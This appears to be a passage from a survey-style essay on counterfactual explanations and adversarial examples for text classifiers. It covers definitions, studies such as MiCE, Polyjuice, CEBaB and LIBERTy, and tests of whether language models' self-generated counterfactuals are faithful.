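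- An input is *misclassified* if its prediction differs from its correct label, f(x′) ≠ y(x′).
- An *adversarial* is a misclassified alternative within a chosen distance ε of x.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand. This definition separates the edited input from how someone uses it.

In the invented example, Edit A ("The film was boring from start to finish") is an alternative, but the classifier labels it correctly, so it can't be an adversarial. Edit B is an adversarial if ε allows two changed words. The classifier also mislabels Edit C ("should have been gripping"), but its prediction doesn't change, so Edit C is neither an alternative nor an adversarial.

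Whether Edit B is also a counterfactual depends on how the distance d is measured. If d counts changed words, Edit A is closer to the original, so Edit B is not a counterfactual. If d compares meanings, Edit B is probably closer, which would make it the counterfactual instead of Edit A. Freiesleben regards the choice of distance as an open problem in both fields, so his definitions do not settle the question.

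Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial also differs from the usual one for text, because it doesn't require the correct label to stay the same. For example, an edit might turn the sports story into a business story while the prediction changes from sport to world news. The new prediction is wrong, so the edited story is an adversarial for Freiesleben if it is close enough to the original. Under the usual definition it isn't one, because the edit changed the correct label. A string of random words may also flip a prediction, but Freiesleben would not call it adversarial because it has no correct label.

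### A classifier that never errs

Freiesleben's main argument uses an imaginary image classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, we can still search for the nearest picture with a different label, and we might find one that looks like a 9. That picture is a counterfactual. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies anything. Counterfactuals can therefore exist without adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

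The conclusion follows only if misclassification is part of what "adversarial" means. DeepFool's definition requires only a changed label, so the picture of the 9 would count as an adversarial perturbation even though the classifier labels it correctly. Wachter and colleagues were correct about DeepFool, which was the method they were discussing. Freiesleben has a better argument, based on how people use the word. An attacker gains nothing from an input that the classifier labels correctly, so nobody would call it an attack. Researchers who work on text usually include misclassification in their definition anyway. Under that definition, the two terms have different meanings, although both can apply to the same text.

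The same formula produces sensible advice about loans and baffling errors about images. Freiesleben suggests that this is because training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images with different labels lie far apart in that space. The nearest input with a different prediction is therefore likely to resemble nothing the classifier has learned from, and its predictions for such inputs are unreliable. A table of incomes and debts has fewer dimensions and simpler links between them. The methods for tables also prefer to change few features, and many add constraints that keep the result close to real data.

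Text resembles both, since most combinations of words are nonsense, as most combinations of pixels are, but a single word can carry as much meaning as an income. What a program finds therefore depends heavily on which edits it can try. TextFooler looks for replacements with similar meanings and often produces edits like B. MiCE gives its language model a target label and tends to produce edits like A. Neither program checks whether its edits change the gold label, so each can also produce the other kind. For example, TextFooler's "terribly jointed" arguably changed the gold label.

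Freiesleben's other distinction is that closeness to the original input matters more for a counterfactual explanation than for an adversarial example. Suppose a higher salary alone would have got a woman her loan, but the bank shows her a slightly more distant alternative in which she is also a man. The change of gender made no difference to the prediction, but she would reasonably take it for one of the causes. An adversarial input that is a little further away still fools the model, and it may fool other models more reliably.

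An idle change, such as MiCE's change from "town" to "house" in the letter to Ann, can mislead the reader of an edited text in the same way. If distance is the number of changed words, the nearest edit that flips a prediction can't contain an idle change, because undoing that change would give a nearer edit that still flips it. But programs such as MiCE aren't guaranteed to find the nearest edit, so many published counterfactuals for text are, strictly, only alternatives. Freiesleben treats closeness as the less important of his two distinctions. A counterfactual may still be a useful explanation if it isn't quite the nearest, but an adversarial example must be misclassified to be an attack.

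### What the formal comparisons tested

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared explanation methods and attack methods mathematically. In the simplest case, the classifier computes a score g(x) = w·x + b from a list of numbers x and gives one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. The decision boundary is then flat, and the shortest way to it is straight ahead. DeepFool takes the step

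δ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and the score is −5, the step is (0.6, 0.8), which brings the score to exactly zero. The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises a sum instead:

(g(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the score towards a target s, and the second keeps the change small. With s = 0 and d as the squared distance, the solution approaches DeepFool's step as λ approaches zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a larger value of λ at which they say the two steps are identical, but their own formula doesn't support this, since that value would leave the score in the example at −0.2. The error doesn't affect the main point, which is that two programs looking for the nearest point on the same flat boundary, using the same distance, must find the same point, whatever the result is used for.

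For curved boundaries, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a linear approximation to derive limits on how far apart a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example can be. The two tend to be closer when the original input is near the boundary. They tested this on artificial data and three tables (census records, defendants released on bail, and credit applications). They also compared how the methods ranked features by the amount each feature was changed. When the explanation and attack methods were of the same type (both following gradients, or both searching the latent space of a generative model), the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00. For mixed pairs it was as low as 0.63. So whether a method was meant to explain or to attack made little difference by itself.

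The set-up makes this agreement less surprising. An adversarial example in these tests only had to flip the prediction, and nobody checked whether the new prediction was wrong. To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues also let the explanation methods change every feature, including ones that no applicant could change, which removed one of the requirements on Verma's list. The study therefore shows that the two kinds of search agree under the same constraints, but not that an explanation and an attack are the same thing. It also included no text data.

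Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use the overlap to train classifiers in *Counterfactual Training*. During training, their program shifts an example step by step towards another label. They call the points on the way "nascent" counterfactuals, and call a counterfactual "mature" once the classifier gives the target label a high enough probability. The program compares the mature ones with real examples of the target label, so that the classifier's counterfactuals become more realistic. It uses the nascent ones as adversarial examples. From each path it takes the most strongly altered point at which no feature has moved by more than ε, and trains the classifier to give that point the original label.

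As Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, this is not Freiesleben's distinction. A nascent counterfactual need not be misclassified, and the classifier may not have changed its prediction yet. It counts as adversarial only because the change is assumed to be too small to affect the correct label. They tested the program on four artificial datasets, four tables of census, housing and credit data, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report that all the classifiers became more robust to attacks.

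The assumption that small changes keep the correct label is much less safe for text, so a text version of this training would need another way to tell which edits keep it.

### Must the correct label change too?

So far, a counterfactual has meant any close input that flips the prediction. In their survey, Madsen and colleagues say that a counterfactual for text should also have a different gold label from the original, whereas an adversarial example keeps the same one. They cite for this distinction the paper in which Ross and colleagues introduced MiCE.

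That paper supports only the half about adversarial examples. Ross and colleagues do describe these as edits that leave the true label unchanged. But they define a contrastive edit, their term for what MiCE produces, as any edit e of a text x that gives it the chosen contrast label y_c:

f(e(x)) = y_c

The gold label doesn't appear in this definition. Ross and colleagues write that contrastive edits "place no such constraint on model correctness". They add in a footnote that MiCE's edits need not resemble the edits humans make to change the gold label, because MiCE's edits explain the classifier's behaviour. They also distinguish their work from research that changes true labels for evaluation or training data. Madsen and colleagues cite this paper for their condition, but Ross and colleagues take the opposite view in it.

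Ross and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They state that attack programs based on paraphrases and word replacement "cannot be used to generate contrastive edits", but by their own definition such programs can. When a classifier has only two labels, any edit that flips the prediction reaches the contrast label, whether or not the meaning has changed. They also warn that MiCE could help attackers, for example by rewording hate speech slightly until a filter for toxic language lets it through.

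A closer look at the condition shows what it would exclude. Suppose a classifier has two labels and an edit has flipped its prediction. Four cases are possible:

| Original prediction | Gold label | New prediction | Under Madsen and colleagues' condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes | Right | Counterfactual |
| Right | Stays | Wrong | Adversarial example |
| Wrong | Changes | Wrong | Counterfactual |
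| Wrong | Stays | Right | Neither |

If the original prediction was right, the condition works well and excludes only adversarial examples. If the prediction was wrong, the condition excludes every edit that corrects the mistake and accepts only edits on which the classifier makes the opposite mistake.

One of MiCE's edits falls into the excluded group. After MiCE reworded the nervous passenger's joke, the classifier gave the right answer, "only once". That was also the right answer before the edit, so the gold label hadn't changed. Ross and colleagues present this edit as useful for debugging. A definition of counterfactual explanation that excludes it is hard to defend.

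Madsen and colleagues could repair the condition by requiring instead that the classifier label the edited text correctly. This would keep the edit about the passenger and remove the odd case in which the classifier is wrong about both texts. It would still exclude adversarial examples, which include some of the most informative edits.

### A film review that went from 7/10 to 4/10

MiCE edited a film review of about 105 words that admires the depth of the characters, praises the "outstanding acting", calls the film fun and ends with "7/10". The classifier, which was right about 95.9% of the IMDB test reviews, labelled it positive. MiCE changed only the score, to "4/10", and the prediction became negative, although Ross and colleagues called the edited text still "overwhelmingly positive".

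They had seen other edits like this and suspected that the classifier was relying on the scores. To check, they took MiCE's edits of 5,000 test reviews and kept the 902 that changed no more than 5% of the text, because a very small edit that flips a prediction is likely to have changed a simple cue. For each token, they divided its share of all removals by its share of the original text, and did the same for insertions. A high ratio means that MiCE removed or inserted the token more often than its frequency would suggest. They excluded tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. The table lists the five tokens with the highest ratios in each group.

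| New prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Six of the ten removed tokens and three of the ten inserted ones are numbers or scores. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore everything else.

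The removals are better evidence for this than the insertions, because MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask. The insertions come from a language model that learned from the gold labels what favourable and unfavourable reviews contain. It may have written "10" because enthusiastic reviewers often do, whether or not it was needed to change the prediction. The analysis also can't show how common the problem is, since the 902 reviews were chosen because a small edit was enough to change the prediction. A more direct test would change only the score in every review that has one and count how often the prediction flips.

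A reader who judges the edited review by its prose will say that it is still favourable. If so, the gold label has not changed and the new prediction is wrong, so a program meant to generate explanations has produced an adversarial example.

But the correct label is debatable. The IMDB dataset's labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, with 7 or more out of 10 counted as positive and 4 or less as negative. Someone who ends a review with "4/10" has presumably given the film four stars, so the edited review would be negative by the dataset's rule. The gold label would then have changed, the new prediction would be right, and Madsen and colleagues could accept the edit as a counterfactual. Whether the edit counts as a counterfactual or an adversarial example therefore depends on who supplies the label, but either way a developer learns that changing the score was enough to change the prediction.

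Freiesleben recognises that his definition relies on correct labels, which may be expensive or unknown. He suggests that a causal model might eventually replace them, and that an adversarial example would then be a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the prediction without justification. This wouldn't settle the case of the film review. The score doesn't cause the reviewer's opinion, but it indicates what that opinion is, and a human reader would also take the score into account. The classifier errs in giving it so much weight.

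### What each rule keeps and loses

Requiring the edit to change the gold label gives explanations that make sense to readers. If a user sees that replacing "gripping" with "boring" makes the prediction negative, she learns that the classifier responds to the reviewer's opinion. If she sees that replacing "gripping" with "riveting" also makes it negative, she may learn only that the classifier sometimes behaves oddly. The flip could be specific to that sentence, so she would not know what to expect from the next one.

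The condition makes the explanations clearer, but it also makes the classifier look better than it is. When the original prediction is right, the condition removes every edit on which the classifier and human readers disagree. Anyone who sees only the remaining edits will conclude that the classifier judges reviews much as people do. Even a classifier that relied heavily on scores could have many sensible-looking edits, because replacing enough praise with complaint would probably flip its prediction too.

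Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves an applicant's race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the decision, although one that changes race does show that the decision depended on it. Similarly, a lack of edits to the scores in film reviews wouldn't show that the classifier ignores the scores, especially if someone had already removed such edits because they didn't change the gold label.

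Their original definition also favours leaving the gold label out. They model an explanation on the sentence "If q were false, S would not believe p", and stress that such statements describe only what S believes, which may not match reality. In their example, S trusts someone because that person is a Capricorn. That is a bad reason to trust anybody, but if it is S's reason, an explanation has to mention it. Browne and Swift make a similar point about hiring. A counterfactual that identifies race, gender or age as the deciding factor explains the decision, even if it only gives us grounds to disregard that decision.

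Madsen and colleagues would not want to lose such findings. They say it might be more interesting to discover that a label flips when "women's chess club" becomes "men's chess club" than when "unpredictable" becomes "unforeseeable". Their survey discusses this under adversarial examples, which they also regard as explanations, so the edit only appears under a different heading. The condition does more harm if someone builds it into a program or a benchmark for counterfactual explanations, because edits like the chess club one would then never reach the person who needs to see them.

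Without the condition, however, a program could reach a flip rate of 100% by exploiting quirks of the classifier, and the flip rate alone would not show that its edits made no sense to readers. A developer also can't tell from a single puzzling flip whether she has found a shortcut or an accident, so Ross and colleagues looked for a pattern across 902 edits.

To explain what a classifier does, it is better to keep every edit that flips the prediction and have people record the gold label of each edited text. These labels are expensive and, as in *Truth or Twist?*, sometimes contested, but applying the stricter condition requires the same labels to decide which edits to discard. If every edit is kept with its label, a developer can see which edited texts the classifier gets wrong.

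Advice to the people a decision affects is different because they may act on it. If a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have got her approved, it is suggesting a change that would also make her better able to repay the loan. If the bank told her that two more pets would have been enough, it would be describing its classifier accurately but also encouraging her to lie on the form.

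## Can texts edited without the model explain the model?

Madsen and colleagues argue that contrast sets cannot explain a model because people write them without using one. If they are right, the same applies to any text that a person or program edits without using the classifier, including many of the counterfactuals that language models now write.

Writing an edit and running the classifier on it are separate steps, but the argument treats them as one. In the invented example, a dataset builder could write Edit A, which replaces "gripping" with "boring", before the classifier exists. The two sentences alone give no information about any classifier. But once someone runs the classifier on both and gets "positive" and "negative", they know that the change was enough to flip this prediction. The same would be true if a program had found the edit by following the classifier's gradients.

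A search that queries the classifier can continue until the prediction flips, but a person editing without the classifier may leave the prediction unchanged.

### Polyjuice

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) deliberately separate generating edits from selecting them in *Polyjuice*. Their program, one of the five methods that McAleese and Keane compared, generates edits without reference to any classifier, and users then select the ones that suit their purpose. For "It is great for kids", its edits include "It is not great for kids", "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids".

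Wu and colleagues made the generator by further training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs came from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets and Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews. A program labeled each pair with one of eight control codes, according to the main kind of change. For "A dog is embraced by the woman", the code "negation" produces "A dog is not embraced by the woman", "quantifier" turns the dog into three dogs, and "shuffle" swaps the dog and the woman.

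Each training example contains the original sentence, a code for the kind of change, the edited sentence with blanks in it, and the words that fill the blanks. Users can therefore choose the kind of change and where it goes, or leave both to the program. Some codes help more than others. The program produced a negation for 5% of test prompts without a code and for 47% with the negation code. For quantifiers, the code raised the share only from 50% to 56%.

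To build contrast sets, Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers to label Polyjuice's edits instead of writing their own. A program picked a varied selection of edits for each original without running the classifiers to be tested. Two workers labelled each edit, and Wu and colleagues kept it only if the two agreed. They then removed every edit with the same gold label as the original, which was 40% to 63% of them, depending on the task. The share is high because Polyjuice generates edits without information about the task, so it can't be directed to change the gold label.

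They tested several public classifiers on each task. The table shows the accuracy and contrast consistency of the best one.

| Task | Original texts | Edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 93.8 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.6 | 72.3 | 56.4 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 87.5 | 75.3 | 61.1 |

The 8.9-point drop on sentiment is close to the 9.6 points BERT lost on the experts' film-review edits. The consistency scores are harder to compare. If each original had exactly one edit, these accuracies would imply a consistency of at least 78.7% on sentiment. The reported 76.1% is lower, probably because workers saw three edits of each original, so some sets contain more than one edit.

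Wu and colleagues estimate that labelling took about 36 seconds per usable edit for sentence pairs, compared with the roughly two minutes Kaushik and colleagues' workers took to write one.

Polyjuice's edits also worked as training data. For sentiment, Wu and colleagues kept a text's edits, including those that preserved its gold label, if at least one edit had changed that label. They compared training on 4,000 original texts plus 2,000 edits with training on 6,000 originals. Accuracy on Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews was 89.7% with the edits and 86.5% without them, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences hardly differed.

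### Selecting edits as explanations

When Wu and colleagues use Polyjuice to explain a prediction, they run the classifier only after the edits have been generated. They first use SHAP, a method that gives each word a weight by hiding words and measuring how the prediction changes. They then look for edits whose effect differs from what they would expect from the weights, because people tend to want explanations of unexpected behaviour.

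In one example, a classifier predicted with 98.2% confidence that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low weight, but replacing it with "woman" flipped the prediction. SHAP gave "depression" a high weight, but replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" did not change the prediction.

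To find such cases, the program computes the average effect of changing each word t:

D(t) = ( s(t) + Σ w(x′) · |p(x) − p(x′)| ) / (n + 1)

Here s(t) is the word's SHAP weight, p is the classifier's probability for its original prediction, and the sum covers the n edits that change t. The factor w(x′) is 1 divided by the number of words the edit changes, so an edit that changes two words counts half for each. Suppose "friend" has a weight of 0.02, and two edits that change only this word lower the probability by 0.70 and 0.40. Then D is 1.12/3, or about 0.37, which is 0.35 more than the SHAP weight. The program picks the word whose D is furthest above its SHAP weight and the word whose D is furthest below, and shows the most extreme edit for each.

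Wu and colleagues call all of these edits counterfactuals, but only those that flip the prediction, such as "woman", are counterfactual explanations in the sense used so far. The "suicidal" edit is a semi-factual. An edit can also be surprising in their sense without exposing an error. For example, many readers would agree with the classifier that a question about helping a woman doesn't duplicate one about helping a friend. But the classifier was plainly wrong to still predict a duplicate when "help" became "find".

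Wu and colleagues tested these explanations on 13 graduate students with experience in explaining models. The students saw a pair of questions, the classifier's prediction and the SHAP weights. They could then write up to ten edits and see the classifier's prediction for each. Finally, they predicted the classifier's output for six new edits. Two were random Polyjuice edits, two were Polyjuice edits chosen to be surprising, and two came from other graduate students who had tried to write surprising ones.

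The participants mispredicted the model's output for 45% of the selected Polyjuice edits, compared with an expected error rate of 50% from guessing. In 84% of their own edits, they had changed words in the top 15% by SHAP weight. One participant replaced "help" with "play with", saw the prediction change to non-duplicate, and wrongly expected "find" to have the same effect.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the selected edits would give users information they lack. The result supports this, although the error rate was high partly because the program chose edits that contradict the SHAP weights, which the participants had just studied. The study also didn't test whether seeing the selected edits helped anyone predict the classifier's behaviour on other texts.

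### Is filtering enough?

In their survey, Madsen and colleagues accept that filtering Polyjuice's edits by their effect on the prediction produces an explanation. But they doubt how well that explanation reflects the classifier, which is "merely used as a filtering step". They prefer MiCE because its search depends more on the classifier.

The difference is smaller than this suggests, because MiCE also filters finished versions by the classifier's output. Madsen and colleagues see an advantage in MiCE's search stopping when the prediction changes, but that stopping rule also checks a finished text. MiCE does go further by using the classifier to decide where to edit and which versions to develop.

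Guidance from the classifier mainly affects how often a method finds an edit that flips the prediction. Polyjuice generates its edits without this guidance, and a filter can only select from the edits it generates. In McAleese and Keane's comparison, Polyjuice flipped far fewer predictions than CLOSS, which searches with the classifier's gradients. A user who wants to know why a classifier gave a particular text its label will therefore often get no answer from Polyjuice. The user can't conclude from this that the prediction is stable, because Polyjuice may have missed an edit that flips it. But an edit from Polyjuice that does flip the prediction is as good evidence as one from MiCE, because in both cases the classifier labelled the original and edited texts.

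### Human edits compared with MiCE's

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with the experts' edits in the film-review contrast set. They used only the 76 items for which the expert's edit had flipped their classifier's prediction. MiCE's edits also flipped the prediction for all 76.

| | Human edits | MiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Size of edit, relative to length of text | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Fluency ratio (1 is best) | 1.01 | 0.949 |

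All 76 human edits meet Ross and colleagues' definition of a contrastive edit, although the people who wrote the edits never consulted the classifier. The human edits were also slightly smaller on average than the edits MiCE found by searching.

The selection leaves out every human edit that changed the gold label without flipping the prediction, so it excludes the cases where the classifier didn't respond to a change that readers noticed. The 76 items therefore can't show how often an edit written without the model explains the model. They also favour edits that affect the classifier and human readers in the same way.

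MiCE and the human experts mostly changed different words. On average, MiCE altered only 29.8% of the original words that the expert had altered. Ross and colleagues suggest that one text may have several informative edits, and Kaushik and colleagues' data support this. When two of their workers revised the same review, the changes they shared made up only 25.5% of everything that either changed. On the same measure, the overlap between MiCE and the experts would be roughly 16%, assuming that MiCE altered about a fifth more words than they did, as the edit sizes suggest. So MiCE may differ from people somewhat more than people differ from one another, though the two comparisons used different editors and reviews.

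Low overlap between two edits doesn't make either one a worse explanation. If replacing the praise in the first paragraph flips the prediction, and so does replacing the praise in the last, each edit shows something true about the classifier. A user who sees only one edit may wrongly conclude that the other paragraph didn't affect the prediction.

### From one prediction to many

A single edit can also suggest a general pattern that doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues give an example with a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The classifier correctly predicted neutral for "A woman is holding a baby by a window" followed by "This woman is looking out the window". Changing "is looking" to "isn't looking" changed the prediction to contradiction, but changing it to "is not looking" left it neutral. An analyst might infer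 from this one pair that the classifier treats "isn't" and "is not" differently in general.

Wu and colleagues checked this by using Polyjuice to add negations to 895 sentence pairs that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" and adding "n't" each changed the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, so the difference in the first example was not typical. But replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" changed the prediction in 92.8% of cases. Some of those new predictions may be correct, but many are wrong. For example, the classifier labelled "No woman is looking out the window" a contradiction of the sentence about the baby.

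Explaining a single prediction requires an edit that flips it, and it doesn't matter how the edit was found. But a set of edits can only describe a classifier's general behaviour if nobody selected them for their effect on the prediction. Wu and colleagues' 92.8% is informative because they counted both the edits that changed the prediction and those that didn't. They could not have computed a meaningful rate from the edits in their user study, because they chose those for being surprising.

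### Measuring the effect of a concept

The strongest counterexample to Madsen and colleagues' claim comes from research that uses such collections to measure how much a concept affects a model's predictions. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers edited one aspect of the dining experience (food, service, ambiance or noise) to make it good or bad or to remove any mention of it, and kept everything else the same. Five other workers then labelled each aspect, and five rated the review from one to five stars. The collection contains 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits, most of the workers who labelled them confirmed the intended change.

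Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which gets four stars. If the ending becomes "and friendly waiter", the review gets five. The effect of the concept on one prediction is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two texts:

effect = f(x with good service) − f(x with bad service)

Suppose a classifier predicts three stars for the review with the rude waiter and five for the one with the friendly waiter, so the effect is +2. In two more pairs that differ only in service, its prediction rises from two stars to three in one pair and stays at four in the other. The average effect of good service is (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1 star.

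Keeping only the pairs in which the prediction changed would raise the average to 1.5 stars and exaggerate how much the classifier relies on service. Writing the pairs without the model helps prevent that bias, although Madsen and colleagues treat it as a disqualification.

Edited pairs separate the effect of service from the effect of food because the description of the food stays the same within each pair. Without such pairs, an analyst might compare all reviews that praise the service with all those that criticise it, but restaurants with good service may also tend to have good food, so the difference would combine the two effects.

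The table shows the average change in stars for human raters and for a BERT classifier trained on the reviews.

| | Bad to good: people | Bad to good: BERT | Bad to unmentioned: people | Bad to unmentioned: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. It ranks the four aspects in the same order as people do, but the sizes of the effects differ. Changing the service or ambiance from bad to good raised BERT's rating over a third more than it raised people's. Removing a complaint about the food raised BERT's rating by 1.00 star, compared with 1.37 for people. Some of these differences may be due to the choice of pairs, because the human figures combine training and test data. The BERT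 columns still describe how BERT behaves, even though people wrote the texts without using it.

But an average can't explain a single prediction. Better service made no difference in the third invented pair, so it would be wrong to tell that restaurant's owner that it would add a star. An average can even be zero if a concept raises some predictions and lowers others. Lemberger and Saillenfest point out that methods that erase a concept from a model's representation of a text have a related limit. These methods usually provide only an overall effect, whereas changing the concept to each of its possible values can show which demographic group a classifier disadvantages.

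Abraham and colleagues built the collection mainly to test other explanation methods by checking how well each one predicted the measured effects. Most did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline replaces the edited review with a different customer's review that has the desired combination of aspects, such as good food and good service, and takes the classifier's prediction for that review. Like the edited reviews, these reviews were written and selected without the classifier's help.

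### Pairs written by language models

Human-written pairs are expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had language models write them. They prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a restaurant review and keep the others fixed, then compared the effect measured with its edit to the effect measured with the human edit from CEBaB. They also tested matching, which instead looks for a similar existing review with the desired aspect.

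The table shows the average error for five classifiers and 24 kinds of change. An error of 0 would mean that a method reproduced the human-based effects exactly.

| Source of the second text | Error |
|---|---|
| T5, trained on human-written pairs | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 |
| Random review with the desired aspect | 0.66 |

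Averaging over ten edits or matches per review reduced the error of every method. Gat and colleagues count it as an advantage that the texts don't depend on the classifier, because a developer can use the same pairs to compare several models, for example by how much each responds to gender. Matching is less accurate than editing here, but up to 1,000 times faster.

They also propose a minimum standard for explanations, called order-faithfulness. An explanation method meets it if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect on the predictions. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while methods that only find correlations in observed data can fail it. The proof assumes that the approximations give the right prediction on average. If a language model also made the food sound worse whenever it made the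 service sound worse, its edits would violate this assumption, and the ranking could be wrong.

The same approach works for a model whose answers to the same question can vary. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman 74% of the time and the 54-year-old man 26% of the time. They then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 now chose the 54-year-old, described as a woman, 70% of the time. The second question could be written without using GPT-3.5, but the two sets of answers show that gender strongly affected its choice.

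Matton and colleagues measure such an effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical:

0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

For larger studies, Matton and colleagues have a second language model identify the concepts in each question and write the edits. Estimates for single questions are unreliable if the model being studied answers each one only a few times, so they fit a statistical model to the whole dataset and assume that related concepts have effects of similar size. This gives an estimate for each question and for the dataset, but each question's estimate then depends partly on the other questions.

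### Are human edits the right standard?

Gat and colleagues judged language models by how closely they reproduced the effects of human edits. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that human edits are only an approximation. An editor changes an existing text, whereas the effect of a concept depends on what the text would have been if the concept had been different from the start. For example, if gender affects which jobs people get, a CV from the same person with a different gender might list different work experience, but an editor might change only the words that indicate gender.

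Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the texts from a causal model they specify in advance. In their CV dataset, equations determine how gender affects education and work experience, and how these affect the candidate's quality. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the resulting values, a short description of the author and a template. To produce the counterfactual, the program changes the gender, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same description and template. A second dataset contains interviews with nurses about workplace violence, and a third contains posts describing medical symptoms.

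The ranking of methods reversed when they were measured against these pairs. Edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best of the matching methods. On order-faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, the edits scored 0.49 and matching scored 0.74. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short reviews.

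That is plausible, but the new test also favours matching. The matching methods choose from texts produced by the same causal model and GPT-4o prompts as the reference texts, so their candidates resemble the reference texts in ways that an edited text may not. In ordinary use, nobody knows the true causal model, and the available texts may fit it less well. The reversal shows that the measured quality of an explanation depends on what "everything else the same" means, but it doesn't establish that matching is generally better.

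Toker and colleagues also used their pairs to compare how strongly five models respond to each concept. They report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 respond less than the models trained on the data, particularly to race, gender and age, and suggest that the companies' safety training is the reason. In the CV dataset, changing the candidate's race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.417, compared with a true effect of 0.636 in the causal model. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o responded to race more than any of the other four models. Its predictions moved by 0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484.

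## What do language models produce when asked to explain themselves by counterfactuals?

A large language model can classify a text and then write an edited version meant to explain the label it chose. This requires no access to the model's gradients and no separately trained editor like the one MiCE uses. The edit implies a prediction that the model would give the edited text the other label. Researchers can check this prediction by running the model again on the edited text, which they can't do with most prose explanations.

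### A test in three steps

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), who also wrote the survey discussed above, turned this check into a test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* It works like this with the invented film review:

1. The model classifies "The film was gripping from start to finish" as positive.
2. The researcher asks it to make as few changes as possible so that the sentiment becomes negative. It might write Edit A, which replaces "gripping" with "boring".
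3. In a new conversation, the model classifies the edited text. If it answers "negative", the explanation passes.

Suppose the model had written Edit C ("The film should have been gripping from start to finish"). The sentence is fluent and readers would take it as a complaint, so the gold label has changed. But if the model still answers "positive" in the third step, Edit C is not a counterfactual explanation, because the model's forecast that the edit would change its answer was false. Anyone who believed the forecast would wrongly think that adding "should have been" changes the model's answer.

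Edit C could still be used as a test item once a person confirms its new gold label, because it exposes over-stability. But a test containing only failed self-explanations would make the model look worse than it is.

Madsen and colleagues tested five models (two sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B) on film reviews, two kinds of reading question, and pairs of texts where the model had to decide whether one follows from the other. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on the film reviews, and Falcon did poorly on every task.

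They discarded every text that a model had misclassified, because they asked the model to change the label to the opposite of the gold label. If a model had wrongly called a favourable review negative, it could have "changed" the label to negative by returning the review untouched. The later studies avoid this by starting from the model's own prediction. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, argue that gold labels should not be used in such a test, since they reflect what people think the model should do. Their procedure also keeps the model's mistakes, which are often the predictions that most need explaining.

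### Why the last step needs a new conversation

If the third step takes place in the same conversation, the model's input still includes the request for a particular label, and the model may simply give that label. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured this effect by running the step with and without the earlier conversation. They tested seven models ranging in size from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table shows the results for two of them, as the share of edits that received the intended label.

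| Task | Llama-3.3-70B: new conversation | Same conversation | Mistral-Small-24B: new conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Yes/no decisions about a person | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
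| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |

The gap is largest in mathematics, where a model that still has the requested answer in its context can repeat it without doing the calculation. In a new conversation, three of the other five models also reached the requested answer in fewer than 5% of cases, and the remaining two did so in 6%.

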